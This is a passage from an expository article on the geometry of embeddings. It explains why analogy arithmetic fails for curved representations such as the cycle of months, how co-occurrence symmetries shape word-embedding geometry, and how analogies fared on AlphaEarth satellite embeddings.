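| August | (−0.866, −0.5) | 1.04 |

The nearest month is June, so the arithmetic has gone backwards. This happens because the calendar runs upwards at January but downwards at July, on the opposite side of the circle. Ranking the months by cosine also gives June. The strike-out rule doesn't cause the error, since June is closer to the sum than July is.

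The size of the error follows from a little trigonometry. The offset from the month at angle θ to the next month is

(cos(θ + 30°) − cos θ, sin(θ + 30°) − sin θ) = s · (−sin(θ + 15°), cos(θ + 15°))

where s = 2 sin 15°, or about 0.518. The length s is the same for every month, but the direction turns by exactly as much as θ does. If two pairs lie an angle φ apart on the circle, their offsets also differ by φ. Drawn from the same point, the two offsets are the equal sides of an isosceles triangle, and the third side is the error:

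error = 2s · sin(φ/2)

For January and July, φ is 180°, so the error is 2s, or 1.04. The next table uses the January–February offset to find the month after March, April and so on, excluding the three months in each question from the possible answers, as usual.

| Month c | Correct answer | φ | Error | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | April | 60° | 0.52 | April |
| April | May | 90° | 0.73 | May |
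| May | June | 120° | 0.90 | April |
| June | July | 150° | 1.00 | May |
| July | August | 180° | 1.04 | June |
| August | September | 150° | 1.00 | July |
| September | October | 120° | 0.90 | August |
| October | November | 90° | 0.73 | September |
| November | December | 60° | 0.52 | December |

Only three of the nine answers are right, and every wrong one is the month before c. At 60° the error is as long as the offset, so the sum is as close to c as to the correct answer. The same 60° limit follows from Fournier and colleagues' formula for offsets of equal length. April still gives the right answer at 90°, but only because the program excludes April from the possible answers.

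Averaging the offsets, which helped Mikolov and colleagues, fails here because the twelve offsets go all the way round the circle and add up to zero. Their average cosine with one another is −0.09, close to the value for random directions, so this measure doesn't distinguish a perfect ring from noise. The ring shows up only when the offsets are compared by how far apart they are on the circle. Neighbouring offsets, such as January–February and February–March, have a cosine of 0.87, and the cosine falls steadily to −1 for offsets on opposite sides.

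The month is still easy to read. A probe with weights (1, 0) and another with weights (0, 1) return the two coordinates, which together identify the month. A single probe with weights (−1, 0) can also pick out July, because it returns 1 for July, 0.87 for June and August, and less for the rest. Park and colleagues' second sense holds for every month, although no fixed vector moves all twelve months forward.

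A fixed rule that does so exists, but it is a rotation:

(x, y) → (0.866x − 0.5y, 0.5x + 0.866y)

A 30° rotation takes July to (−0.866, −0.5), which is August, and it also takes each of the other eleven months to the next. Rotation is a linear operation because it multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix. The same matrix therefore represents "next month" everywhere on the circle, even though the displacement between consecutive months changes direction.

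The circle has no intrinsic curvature. A 30° step along the arc from any month always reaches the next one. The error arises entirely because the circle bends within the plane while vector arithmetic moves in straight lines.

Offsets can also change direction in a flat space. On a flat map of a town, the offset from a place to the place one kilometre nearer the centre points east for places in the west and west for places in the east. The arithmetic fails here as badly as it does for the months, because it fails whenever offsets change direction, whether or not curvature is the cause.

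### Two answers on a sphere

Intrinsic curvature creates a different problem, even for methods that never leave the surface. The natural counterpart of vector arithmetic on a manifold is to find the direction and length of the geodesic from a to b, carry that direction to c by parallel transport, and travel the same distance from c. On a flat surface this gives c + b − a.

On a sphere of radius 1, let a = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0, 1, 0) be points on the equator, 90° apart, and let b = (0.866, 0, 0.5) be the point 30° north of a. The geodesic from a to b runs due north. That direction is still due north after it is carried along the equator to c, and travelling 30° north from c leads to (0, 0.866, 0.5).

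Exchanging the middle terms gives the question "a is to c as b is to what?" The geodesic from a to c runs due east for 90°, and the direction is still due east when carried up to b. The straightest path leaving b in that direction is a great circle, which slopes away from b's line of latitude towards the equator and reaches it after 90°, at (0, 1, 0). The answer is therefore c itself, which is 30° from the first answer.

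On a flat surface, opposite sides of the figure are equally long. Murena and colleagues use a standard formula to show why this fails on a curved one. Start with a path of length δ, and take a short step of length ε at right angles from each end, using parallel transport to keep the two steps parallel. The distance between the new ends is approximately

δ · (1 − Kε²/2)

where K is the intrinsic curvature, which equals 1/R² on a sphere of radius R. In the example, a and c are 90° apart, but b and the first answer are only 75.5° apart. The formula gives 78°, which is close for such a large figure. Exchanging the middle terms requires both pairs of opposite sides to match, so it works everywhere only if K is zero. Murena and Hartmann later restored the exchange with a rule based on midpoints.

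Murena and colleagues see a possible benefit in the loss. People readily accept that the sun is to the planets as the nucleus is to the electrons, but find it less natural to say that the sun is to the nucleus as the planets are to the electrons. A method that treats these two statements differently may suit some human analogies better than the parallelogram does.

Ordinary addition gives the same answer to both questions, (−0.134, 1, 0.5), which lies off the sphere. It is 0.19 from the first answer and 0.52 from the second. This error is much smaller than for January and July, partly because the offset points mostly north, and "north" stays the same direction along the equator, while "east" turns by the full 90° in this case. On the same surface, the arithmetic can therefore fail badly for one relation and only slightly for another.

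The order of the steps can matter a great deal in practice. In *Skip-gram Word Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space*, Leimeister and Wilson (2018) trained word vectors on 498 million words of Wikipedia in a space with constant negative curvature. Such a space has more and more room further from the centre, which suits tree-like hierarchies. They then answered the 2013 analogy questions using parallel transport, with the steps in both orders.

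| Dimensions | Ordinary flat vectors | Hyperbolic, a→b carried to c | Hyperbolic, a→c carried to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.9% | 22.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 38.7% | 35.4% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 55.1% | 36.4% | 4.4% |

Leimeister and Wilson conclude that an analogy isn't symmetric and that the step from a to b is the one to carry, because it represents the relation. The first order may also do better partly because it ends as far from c as b is from a, and correct answers on this test tend to lie near c. The second order lacks this advantage. A curved space requires a choice between the two orders, which a flat space doesn't, and even the better order did much worse than ordinary vectors in 100 dimensions.

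### What a straight-line readout loses

Curvature also affects distances. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analysed linear probes that look for demographic information, such as gender, in hidden states. In one part of their theory, two groups of hidden states lie on a sphere of curvature κ, separated by a distance r along its surface. A linear probe works with the coordinates of the surrounding space, so the separation available to it is the chord, the straight line through the sphere:

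chord = r · sin(√κ r/2) / (√κ r/2)

The fraction is the chord factor. The sphere has radius 1/√κ, so the two groups are an angle of √κ r apart. The chord is twice the radius times the sine of half that angle. The factor is close to 1 for short distances, 0.90 for a quarter of the way round the sphere, and 0.64 for opposite points. The chord can never exceed the diameter, 2/√κ.

Hai and Li measure a probe's performance by the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the groups are compact, the best linear probe has an AUC of about

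Φ(chord / (√2 σ))

where σ is the spread within each group along the chord and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ is 1 and the groups are at opposite points of a sphere of radius 1. Their distance along the surface is 3.14, which would give an AUC of 0.99 if the surface were flat. The chord is only 2, so the AUC is 0.92. On a sphere half that size, opposite groups have an AUC of 0.76 instead of 0.87.

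On artificial spheres of known curvature, the formula matched the measured AUC to within 0.013. Hai and Li found that nonlinear probes, which can follow a curved surface, recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. A method that was given the true sphere and measured distances along its surface did no better, because the noise filled the whole surrounding space and so blurred positions along the surface too. In that setting, the loss came from the shape of the data.

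The ceiling also doesn't explain any failure on the simplest real tests, where the probes were almost perfect. In six language models, matched sentences that differ only in a word such as *man* or *woman* formed groups at least eight times as far apart as their internal spread. The formula is also specific to round spheres. A rolled-up sheet shortens chords too, though its intrinsic curvature is zero, so intrinsic curvature alone does not determine what a linear probe loses.

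### When is a curved space flat enough?

Whether the arithmetic fails depends on the scale of the analogy compared with the scale of the bending. Geometers describe the latter with the reach, which is how far one can move away from a manifold in any direction and still have a single closest point on it. For a circle or a sphere, the reach is the radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on it. A small reach can mean that the manifold bends sharply, or that two separate parts of it pass close to each other. *The Chordal Distance Transform of Geometric Loops and its Persistent Homology* (2026) treats the reach as the length scale below which flat geometry is a good approximation.

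Lieutier and Wintraecken (2024), in *Manifolds of positive reach, differentiability, tangent variation, and attaining the reach*, proved the general form of the rule for the months. Between any two points, the tangent space turns by at most

(distance along the manifold) / (local reach)

in radians, where the local reach ignores separate parts that happen to pass nearby. On a circle the turn equals this limit. The next table applies the rule to a circle of radius R. It shows how far an offset misses when it comes from a pair some distance away, and how much the chord shortens that distance.

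| Distance between the pairs | Turn | Error as a share of the offset | Chord as a share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 R | 6° | 10% | 99.96% |
| 0.5 R | 29° | 49% | 99% |
| 1.05 R | 60° | 100% | 95% |
| 3.14 R | 180° | 200% | 64% |

Directions become inaccurate much sooner than distances do. At half a radius, straight-line distances are still accurate to about 1%, but an offset misses by half its length. Finding that distances look flat therefore gives a researcher little reason to trust the arithmetic.

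The tolerable error depends on how close together the points are. Neighbouring months are 0.518 apart, so the nearest-neighbour search is guaranteed to succeed only if the error is below half that distance, 0.259. This requires the pairs to be less than 29° apart, slightly less than one month. Larger errors may still give the right answer, as they did for April and May, but only if the nearest wrong answer happens to be further away or the rules exclude it.

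*Curveball Steering* (2026) tested how curvature affects steering, using artificial data that formed two groups on patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. The curvature varied from 0.1 to 20. Steering along a straight line did worse than steering along a curved path when the curvature was high, and the gap widened as the curvature increased. Curvature is the natural explanation for the widening gap because the data were artificial and nearly free of noise.

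As distances get shorter, the disagreement between the two orders of parallel transport shrinks much faster than the error from turning. If you take two steps of length 0.1 at right angles on a sphere of radius 1, the two orders end only 0.0007 apart, or 0.7% of a step. An offset of the same length, moved 0.1 in the direction it points, misses by 10% of its length. So over short distances, extrinsic bending can spoil the addition of offsets even when intrinsic curvature has no measurable effect on where the two orders end.

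## Why does training produce flat directions for some concepts and curves for others?

Word2vec puts the months on a ring and makes *queen* − *king* parallel to *woman* − *man* because of how often each pair of words occurs close together in the training text. Nothing in its design specifies either pattern. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups derived the shape of an embedding from these counts. Their results explain why gender can have a constant offset but "one month later" cannot.

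### From word counts to coordinates

Let P(i) be the frequency of word i in a body of text, and P(i, j) the frequency with which words i and j fall within the same window of a few words. If the words were unrelated, P(i, j) would equal P(i) × P(j). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the real frequency with this chance level:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

The PMI of two words is zero if they occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if they do so more often, and negative if less often. A pair that occurs together twice as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0.69.

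The PMI values for all pairs form a square matrix, with one row and one column for each word. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec in effect looks for vectors whose dot products reproduce this matrix. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a later result that gives the vectors explicitly. It relies on the matrix's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one for each word, that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue, λ. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embedding:

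coordinate of word i = √|λ| × (entry for word i in the eigenvector)

An embedding with 300 numbers per word uses the PMI matrix's 300 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which capture the broadest patterns in the counts. Predicting the embedding's shape therefore means finding these eigenvectors. (The exact result replaces PMI with a close approximation that stays between −2 and 2.)

### Independent attributes give parallelograms

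*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) treats each word as a list of yes/no attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine, each coded as +1 or −1. Its main assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, agreement on an attribute multiplies the co-occurrence of two words by 1 + s, and disagreement multiplies it by 1 − s, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

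A logarithm turns this product into a sum. If the two words have the values a and b for an attribute, that attribute contributes

δ + γab, where γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

to their PMI. The product ab is 1 when the words agree and −1 when they disagree, and δ is the same in both cases. For any fixed second word, the PMI is therefore a constant plus a fixed amount for each attribute of the first word. Mathematicians call such an expression affine.

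The eigenvectors are then affine in the attributes too. Apart from a constant that all words share, the embedding has one coordinate per attribute, equal to √γ or −√γ. Switching a word from masculine to feminine changes the gender coordinate by 2√γ and leaves the others unchanged. This offset is the same for every pair, so the parallelograms are exact.

Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.5 for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*. The next table shows how often each word occurs near *king*.

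| Word | Royalty factor | Gender factor | Ratio to chance | PMI with *king* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.88 |
| queen | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| man | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
| woman | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 |

In the PMI column, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 0.88 + 0.51 − 1.61 = −0.22, which is the value for *queen*. The same holds for co-occurrence with the other three words. The value of γ is 0.69 for royalty and 0.55 for gender, and taking square roots gives the coordinates:

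| Word | Royalty coordinate | Gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.83 | −0.74 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.74 |
| king | 0.83 | −0.74 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.74 |

The offset is (0, 1.48) for both pairs. If the embedding could represent only the stronger attribute (royalty), *king* and *queen* would have the same vector and the analogy would be impossible to solve. This is why accuracy rises at first as an embedding gains dimensions.

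The analogy fails without the logarithm. In the column of raw ratios, *king* − *man* + *woman* gives 2.0, but *queen* is 0.8. Multiplying the royalty and gender factors creates a term that depends on both attributes together, and this term adds its own eigenvector. The eigenvector's entries are positive for *man* and *queen* and negative for *woman* and *king*, so the coordinate falls from *man* to *woman* but rises from *king* to *queen*. Once the embedding includes this coordinate, the two offsets in the example are about 76° apart.

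With many attributes, the combination of two strong ones can have a larger eigenvalue than a single weak one. An embedding built from raw ratios therefore includes these combinations before it includes every single attribute, and adding dimensions eventually makes it worse. In simulations with eight attributes, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings built from logarithms answered every analogy correctly once they had eight dimensions, while those built from raw ratios lost accuracy as dimensions were added. On Wikipedia text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the 2013 test set, embeddings built from logarithms also did better than those built from raw ratios, and levelled off in accuracy at high dimensions.

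For each relation, Korchinski and colleagues also erased the most obvious evidence for the parallelograms, the co-occurrences between the two words of each pair, such as *king* with *queen* and *man* with *woman*. Accuracy on Wikipedia hardly changed. In their model, this is because gender affects a word's co-occurrence with the whole vocabulary, and the erased entries are a tiny part of the co-occurrence matrix.

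Earlier theories by Arora and colleagues, and later by Ethayarajh and colleagues, assumed that the ratio of any word's probability of occurring near *king* to its probability of occurring near *queen* is roughly the same as its ratio for *man* and *woman*. If this rule held exactly and the embedding kept every dimension, the word vectors would form parallelograms. Korchinski and colleagues object that the argument doesn't establish how accurate the rule is or how many dimensions it needs. In their own model, the rule follows from the independence of the attributes. They also reject Arora and colleagues' assumption that words spread evenly in every direction of a hidden semantic space, because the leading eigenvalues would then be equal, and on Wikipedia they vary widely. Allen and Hospedales proposed a different theory based on paraphrases, but Fournier and Dunbar found that it did not fit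 real text.

The new model predicts that the offsets of a relation are exactly parallel, but even the inflectional offsets that Fournier and colleagues measured in word2vec were far from parallel. Korchinski and colleagues show that moderate noise in the counts does little harm, but they leave out words with several meanings, such as *bank*. Real attributes may also interact. If gender changes the contexts of royal words more than those of common ones, the combined term returns even with logarithms, and the offsets stop being parallel even though the data contain no continuous curve.

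### Distance along a continuum gives curves

How often the names of two months occur together depends on the number of months between them, which doesn't fit a list of independent yes/no attributes. *January* and *February*, for example, occur together about as often as *November* and *December*. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount leaves their co-occurrence unchanged.

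Under this assumption, each row of the months' matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. Give each month an angle θ, in steps of 30°, and make a list of the values of cos θ. When the matrix multiplies this list, it adds up the values for the other months, giving equal weight to the month an angle φ ahead and the month φ behind. Each such pair adds up to

cos(θ + φ) + cos(θ − φ) = 2 cos φ × cos θ

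This is a multiple of cos θ, so the sum over all the months is too, and the list of cosines is an eigenvector. The same argument works for sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on. Apart from an overall scale, the embedding of the month at angle θ is

(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the next two go around twice a year. In real text, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance. For a large number of evenly spaced words, the size of each wave is then

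aₙ = √[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)]

where σ is larger when co-occurrence falls more slowly. Slower waves are larger, so the circle dominates and the faster waves add ripples to it.

The months can't lie along a straight line because their vectors all have the same length. Translation symmetry gives every month the same PMI with itself, so every vector has the same dot product with itself, which is its squared length. The points therefore lie on a sphere around the origin, and a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points. That is enough for the two values of a yes/no attribute but not for three or more months.

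Historical years have a beginning and an end, so their curve doesn't close. If x runs from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last, the coordinates are a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x) and so on, each shifted and scaled to a standard form. The frequencies kₙ are no longer whole multiples of one another. The first two coordinates trace an open loop, and the rest add ripples.

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and with hidden states from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Both contained the loop of months and the rippled curve of years. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but often not their overall scale. Some deviations have clear causes. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which many Wikipedia articles discuss, and *May* lies off the loop in word embeddings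 because it is also a verb.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the test on 17 million words of Wikipedia. Distance around the calendar alone explained 87% of the variation in the months' co-occurrence. They also rotated the predicted positions to fit the first four coordinates. The average cosine between each month's predicted and actual positions was then 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the months' names.

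The ripples make vector arithmetic harder than it would be on a plain circle of months. Each wave turns the offset at its own rate, the second twice as fast as the first. The second wave is smaller, but it accounts for more than half of the squared length of a one-month offset because a month is a bigger step on a loop that goes around twice a year. The next table shows how well a one-month offset agrees with the same offset elsewhere in the year, using the eigenvalues from Storan and colleagues' embeddings, averaged within each wave.

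| Distance between the pairs | Cosine, circle only | Cosine, circle and second wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 2 months | 0.50 | −0.12 |
| 3 months | 0.00 | −0.62 |
| 4 months | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 months | −0.87 | −0.02 |
| 6 months | −1.00 | 0.24 |

Offsets two months apart are already at slightly more than a right angle to each other, instead of reaching a right angle at three months. At six months they are slightly aligned again, because the second wave has completed a full cycle.

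### Months without each other

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the ring depends on sentences that mention two months. They describe the test as removing all such sentences, but they edited the co-occurrence matrix instead, setting the value for every pair of months to the level expected by chance. They then built 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and their dot products closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

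The rest of the vocabulary still contains the information. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* and *hurricane* are also seasonal. In a smaller test that kept only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, the ring reappeared even though the matrix had no information about pairs of months. The number words *one* to *seventeen*, which are not seasonal, did not restore it.

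Karkada and colleagues explain this in much the same way that Korchinski and colleagues explain why parallelograms survive. The seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, while the entries for pairs of months always fill just 144 cells of the matrix. So a curve of this kind depends on the vocabulary as a whole, and editing a few sentences in the training text is unlikely to straighten it.

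### Reading a year from a curve

The same theory explains why linear probes can read a date from a curved representation. A straight line is itself a sum of waves. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

A probe that weights each coordinate correctly can therefore recover x. One sine wave leaves 39% of the variance in x unexplained, and five leave 11%.

Karkada and colleagues trained probes on the embeddings of 60 years chosen at random from 1900 to 2020, tested them on the remaining years, and repeated this 100 times. Accuracy on the training years improved with each added coordinate, at about the predicted rate. With as many coordinates as training years, the probes fitted those years perfectly but did badly on the others. A standard penalty on large weights removed this overfitting.

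A probe can therefore read the year accurately even though no single offset means "ten years later" along the whole curve.

### Chords and stars

Shifting the calendar is one kind of symmetry, and Storan and colleagues proved a more general result for any group of symmetries, meaning a set of rearrangements that leave co-occurrence unchanged. The group determines which patterns the coordinates can follow, and the text determines the size of each pattern.

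They tested this on the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. How often two chords occur together barely changes when both are moved up or down by the same interval, or when both are inverted, which swaps major and minor. These two symmetries explained 82% of the variation in co-occurrence. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major and one of minor chords, and the average cosine between predicted and actual positions was 0.98. The order around the rings is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory.

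Stars in the night sky produce a curved surface if the co-occurrence of two stars depends only on the angle between them. Their coordinates are then spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. The three simplest harmonics place the stars on an ordinary globe, and the others add ripples to it. Unlike the loop of months, this globe has intrinsic curvature.

Storan and colleagues found this pattern in hidden states of Mistral Large 2, a language model with 123 billion parameters. The average cosine between actual and predicted positions was 0.92 for the globe and 0.73 for the first set of ripples. The link to word counts is weaker here. In four stargazing guides totaling 131,000 words, the cosine for the globe was 0.55, compared with 0.22 expected by chance, and they found no sign of the sky's layout in 17 million words of Wikipedia. Simulations suggested that 32 to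 64 times as much stargazing text would produce a globe as clear as the model's. A model this large may well have been trained on that much, but the researchers did not examine its training data.

### Both kinds in one space

A single embedding can hold straight offsets and curves together. Karkada and colleagues analysed a vocabulary in which every word has a season as well as a list of yes/no attributes. If the season and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the logarithm separates them:

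PMI = (a function of the gap between the seasons) + (a constant) + (the sum of γab over the attributes)

The seasonal eigenvectors are at right angles to the attribute eigenvectors, so the embedding forms a loop in some dimensions and the corners of a box in others. Switching a yes/no attribute adds the same vector in every season. Moving one month later adds a vector that depends on the starting month but not on the word's other attributes. Independence therefore keeps an offset the same when other attributes change, but not when the starting value of the attribute itself changes.

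When categories form a tree, offsets can change from branch to branch without a smooth curve. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, and found that words co-occur less the more steps separate them in the tree. As a result, the leading eigenvectors separate the broadest branches first, such as plants from animals, and finer ones later, such as birds from fish. In the idealised theory, each split has its own direction, so the offset from *bird* to *fish* is at right angles to the offset from *flower* to *tree*.

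| Attribute | Example | Co-occurrence depends on | Offset for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Masculine or feminine | Whether the words agree | The same everywhere |
| Cyclic | Month | Distance around the cycle | Turns with the starting point |
| Continuous | Historical year | Distance along the line | Turns with the starting point |
| Hierarchical | Kind of organism | Steps through the tree | Differs between branches |

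### The limits in deep layers

The proofs apply to word embeddings, where each word has one vector and training uses only pairwise counts. No one has proved that training a language model must produce the same shapes in its hidden states. Storan and colleagues call the extension to language models an "empirical premise", and Nava and Wyart say that developing a theory of how transformers, the usual design for language models, learn such shapes is a challenge for the field.

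Context is the main difficulty for explaining these shapes by co-occurrence counts. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the names of the months alone, *May* stayed off the ring at every layer. When they put each name at the end of "The month of the year is", *May* moved towards its place on the ring over successive layers. The co-occurrence counts in the training text are the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference.

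A language model uses attention to bring information from earlier tokens into the hidden state of the current one. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) averaged the attention between each pair of common tokens over a large body of text, and used these averages to predict each token's mean hidden state, layer by layer. In GPT-2, the cosine between the predicted and actual means stayed above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last layer. Replacing the averages with co-occurrence counts, or reusing the first layer's averages in every layer, made the predictions less accurate.

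Early in the training of three other models, Adler and colleagues could replace all the attention with its averages without making the models worse at predicting text. This stopped working around the time the models began to pick up patterns from their input. Corpus statistics may therefore account for much of the average layout of the tokens, even in a deep model. But steering changes the hidden state of one token in a particular context, and an average over a corpus leaves out what that context contributes.

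## What happened when analogy arithmetic was tried on satellite embeddings?

Embeddings of places on Earth allow a more direct test of vector arithmetic than word embeddings do, because researchers can check the answers against physical measurements. For example, if adding an offset to one place's embedding should lead to a wetter place, researchers can compare rainfall records for the two places. A single offset is also least likely to work everywhere for continuous quantities such as rainfall, temperature and elevation.

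An early attempt, in *Tile2Vec* (2018), looked promising. Jean, Azzari and colleagues trained a neural network to give similar embeddings to satellite images of nearby places. They took the embedding of a rural image from New York, added that of an urban image from San Francisco and subtracted that of a rural image from San Francisco. The nearest embeddings were of urban New York, although the network had been trained only on San Francisco. But Jean and colleagues showed selected examples without a score, and the contrast between urban and rural is coarse.

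*Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) reports a much larger test on a newer model, in which the arithmetic did poorly.

### Unit-length embeddings

The satellite embeddings come from AlphaEarth Foundations, a Google DeepMind model that condenses a year of observations of each 10-metre square of land into 64 numbers. Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (*AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025) trained it on optical and radar images, laser height measurements, elevation, climate records, land-cover maps and text. Every embedding has length 1, so they all lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 64-dimensional space. A penalty during training pushes the embeddings of different places towards right angles to each other, which spreads them over the sphere.

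The embeddings have unit length, so they lie on a sphere, and no three different points on a sphere lie on a straight line. The offset for a continuous property such as "wetter" must therefore change at least slightly from place to place. The change may be negligible between nearby embeddings, but it can matter between embeddings at right angles, which are 1.41 apart, more than the sphere's radius of 1.

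The sum c + b − a usually lies off the sphere as well, but this doesn't harm the search. When all the candidates have the same length, the one with the smallest straight-line distance to the sum also has the highest cosine similarity to it.

Google describes the released embeddings as "designed to be linearly composable", that is, to keep their meaning when users average them to make coarser maps or transform them with vector arithmetic. Averaging is safer because neighbouring squares of land tend to have similar embeddings, and a small patch of a sphere is nearly flat. An analogy may combine places from opposite ends of a country, whose embeddings may be too far apart for that approximation to hold.

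### How many dimensions, and which way do they point?

Rahman and colleagues collected 12.1 million AlphaEarth embeddings at points about 2.75 km apart across the contiguous United States, for each year from 2017 to 2023. They matched each embedding with 26 environmental variables, including rainfall, temperature, elevation, vegetation and soil properties. Some of these variables come from sources that AlphaEarth was also trained on, such as the ERA5-Land climate records, so the embeddings should contain much of this information.

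To find out how many dimensions the embeddings really use, they computed the participation ratio from a sample of a million vectors. If λ₁ is the variance along the first principal component, λ₂ the variance along the second, and so on, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₆₄)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₆₄²)

The ratio equals 64 when every component has the same variance, as in an even spread over the sphere, and 1 when a single component has all the variance. Two components with variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10, or 1.6. For the American embeddings, the ratio is 13.3. The first component accounts for 17.6% of the variance and mostly follows moisture and vegetation. The second accounts for 11.5% and follows temperature.

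The ratio depends on the sample as well as the model. van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, applied the same formula to AlphaEarth embeddings of butterfly habitats in the United Kingdom. The ratio rose as they added sites but levelled off below 10.

The participation ratio describes the whole data set. For the number of dimensions around a single point, Rahman and colleagues used the distances to its k nearest neighbours:

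local dimension = 1 / (average of log(rₖ / rⱼ))

Here rⱼ is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, and the average runs over all the neighbours closer than the k-th. The formula works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions, so more of the neighbours lie near the outer edge. Half of a point's 20 nearest neighbours typically lie within 71% of the distance to the twentieth in two dimensions, and within 93% in ten.

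The average local dimension over 200,000 points was 10.4 with 20 neighbours and 9.3 with 100. It was lowest on the Great Plains and highest along mountain fronts and at boundaries between ecosystem types. Rahman and colleagues take the gap between 10.4 and the participation ratio of 13.3 as a sign of curvature. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional around every point but has a participation ratio of 2. Separate flat clusters that point in different directions could also produce a gap.

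At each of 10,000 places, they then computed the principal components of the 100 nearest neighbours, which covered an area about 25 to 50 km across. They measured the cosine between the first local component and the first component for the whole country, ignoring the cosine's sign because the sign of a component is arbitrary. The average was 0.169, an angle of about 80°. The moisture and vegetation axis that dominates the country is therefore rarely the main axis of variation within a neighbourhood.

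Rahman and colleagues call an alignment of 0.169 barely better than chance, which they put at 0.125. But their formula for chance, √(2/(π × 64)), gives 0.100, and they use 0.10 later in the paper. Relative to 0.10, the alignment is about 1.7 times chance, which is still very weak. Larger neighbourhoods raised the average only a little, from 0.150 with 20 neighbours to 0.210 with 2,000.

The last measurement compared the tangent spaces at adjacent places. The angle between them was more than 60° at 84% of the places, and the angles were largest in the mountainous West. On the circle of months, a 60° turn makes the error as long as the offset. The comparison with the circle is rough, because a tangent space with about ten dimensions can turn sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, and an offset is affected only if its own direction turns.

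### Making a place wetter

Rahman and colleagues tried three kinds of arithmetic. The simplest, which they call a targeted shift, tries to change one property of a place and leave the rest alone. They chose 500 starting places and six properties: rainfall, temperature, a vegetation index, elevation, soil carbon and evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants release into the air). At each place they took the ten leading principal components of the 100 nearest neighbours and picked the one that correlated best with the property. They then computed

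new point = e + n × σ × v

where e is the embedding of the starting place, v is the chosen component (with length 1), σ is the standard deviation of the neighbours along v, and n ranges from 0.5 to 2. Finally, they looked up the nearest real embedding to the new point and compared the two places' environmental records.

For comparison, they repeated the shift with a component computed for the whole country and with a random direction. The countrywide component changed the intended property barely more than the random direction did. The local component changed it somewhat more, but also changed other properties substantially.

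Property transfer is more ambitious. It seeks, for example, an embedding with a forested mountain's terrain and vegetation but a wet lowland's rainfall. Rahman and colleagues found the local components at the mountain that correlated best with rainfall, replaced their values with the lowland's, and left the others unchanged. This can work only if rainfall has its own components. On many mountains, rainfall doesn't vary independently of elevation and vegetation, so changing rainfall alone may produce an embedding that matches no real place.

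The third experiment tests the analogy itself. It takes two places, A and B, that differ mainly in one property. For example, A might be dry and B wet, with similar terrain. Adding the offset from A to B to the embedding of a third place, C, should then give the embedding of a place like C but as wet as B. Rahman and colleagues tried both the plain offset and the offset projected onto the tangent space at C.

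They report that the results for both property transfer and analogy did not match the expected environmental profiles, but they give no figures. Readers therefore cannot tell whether these methods failed completely or did a little better than chance, or whether projecting the offset helped.

The paper also describes the offset as B − A, which is usual, but gives the analogy formula as A − B + C, which reverses the sign. If the rainfall coordinates of A, B and C are 1, 3 and 1, the usual formula, C + B − A, gives 3, as intended. The printed formula gives −1, which makes a dry place drier. This may be only a slip in the text, and the code that Rahman and colleagues released should show which version they ran. If they ran the printed one, the poor result would not be evidence against analogies, because the arithmetic would have moved every place in the wrong direction.

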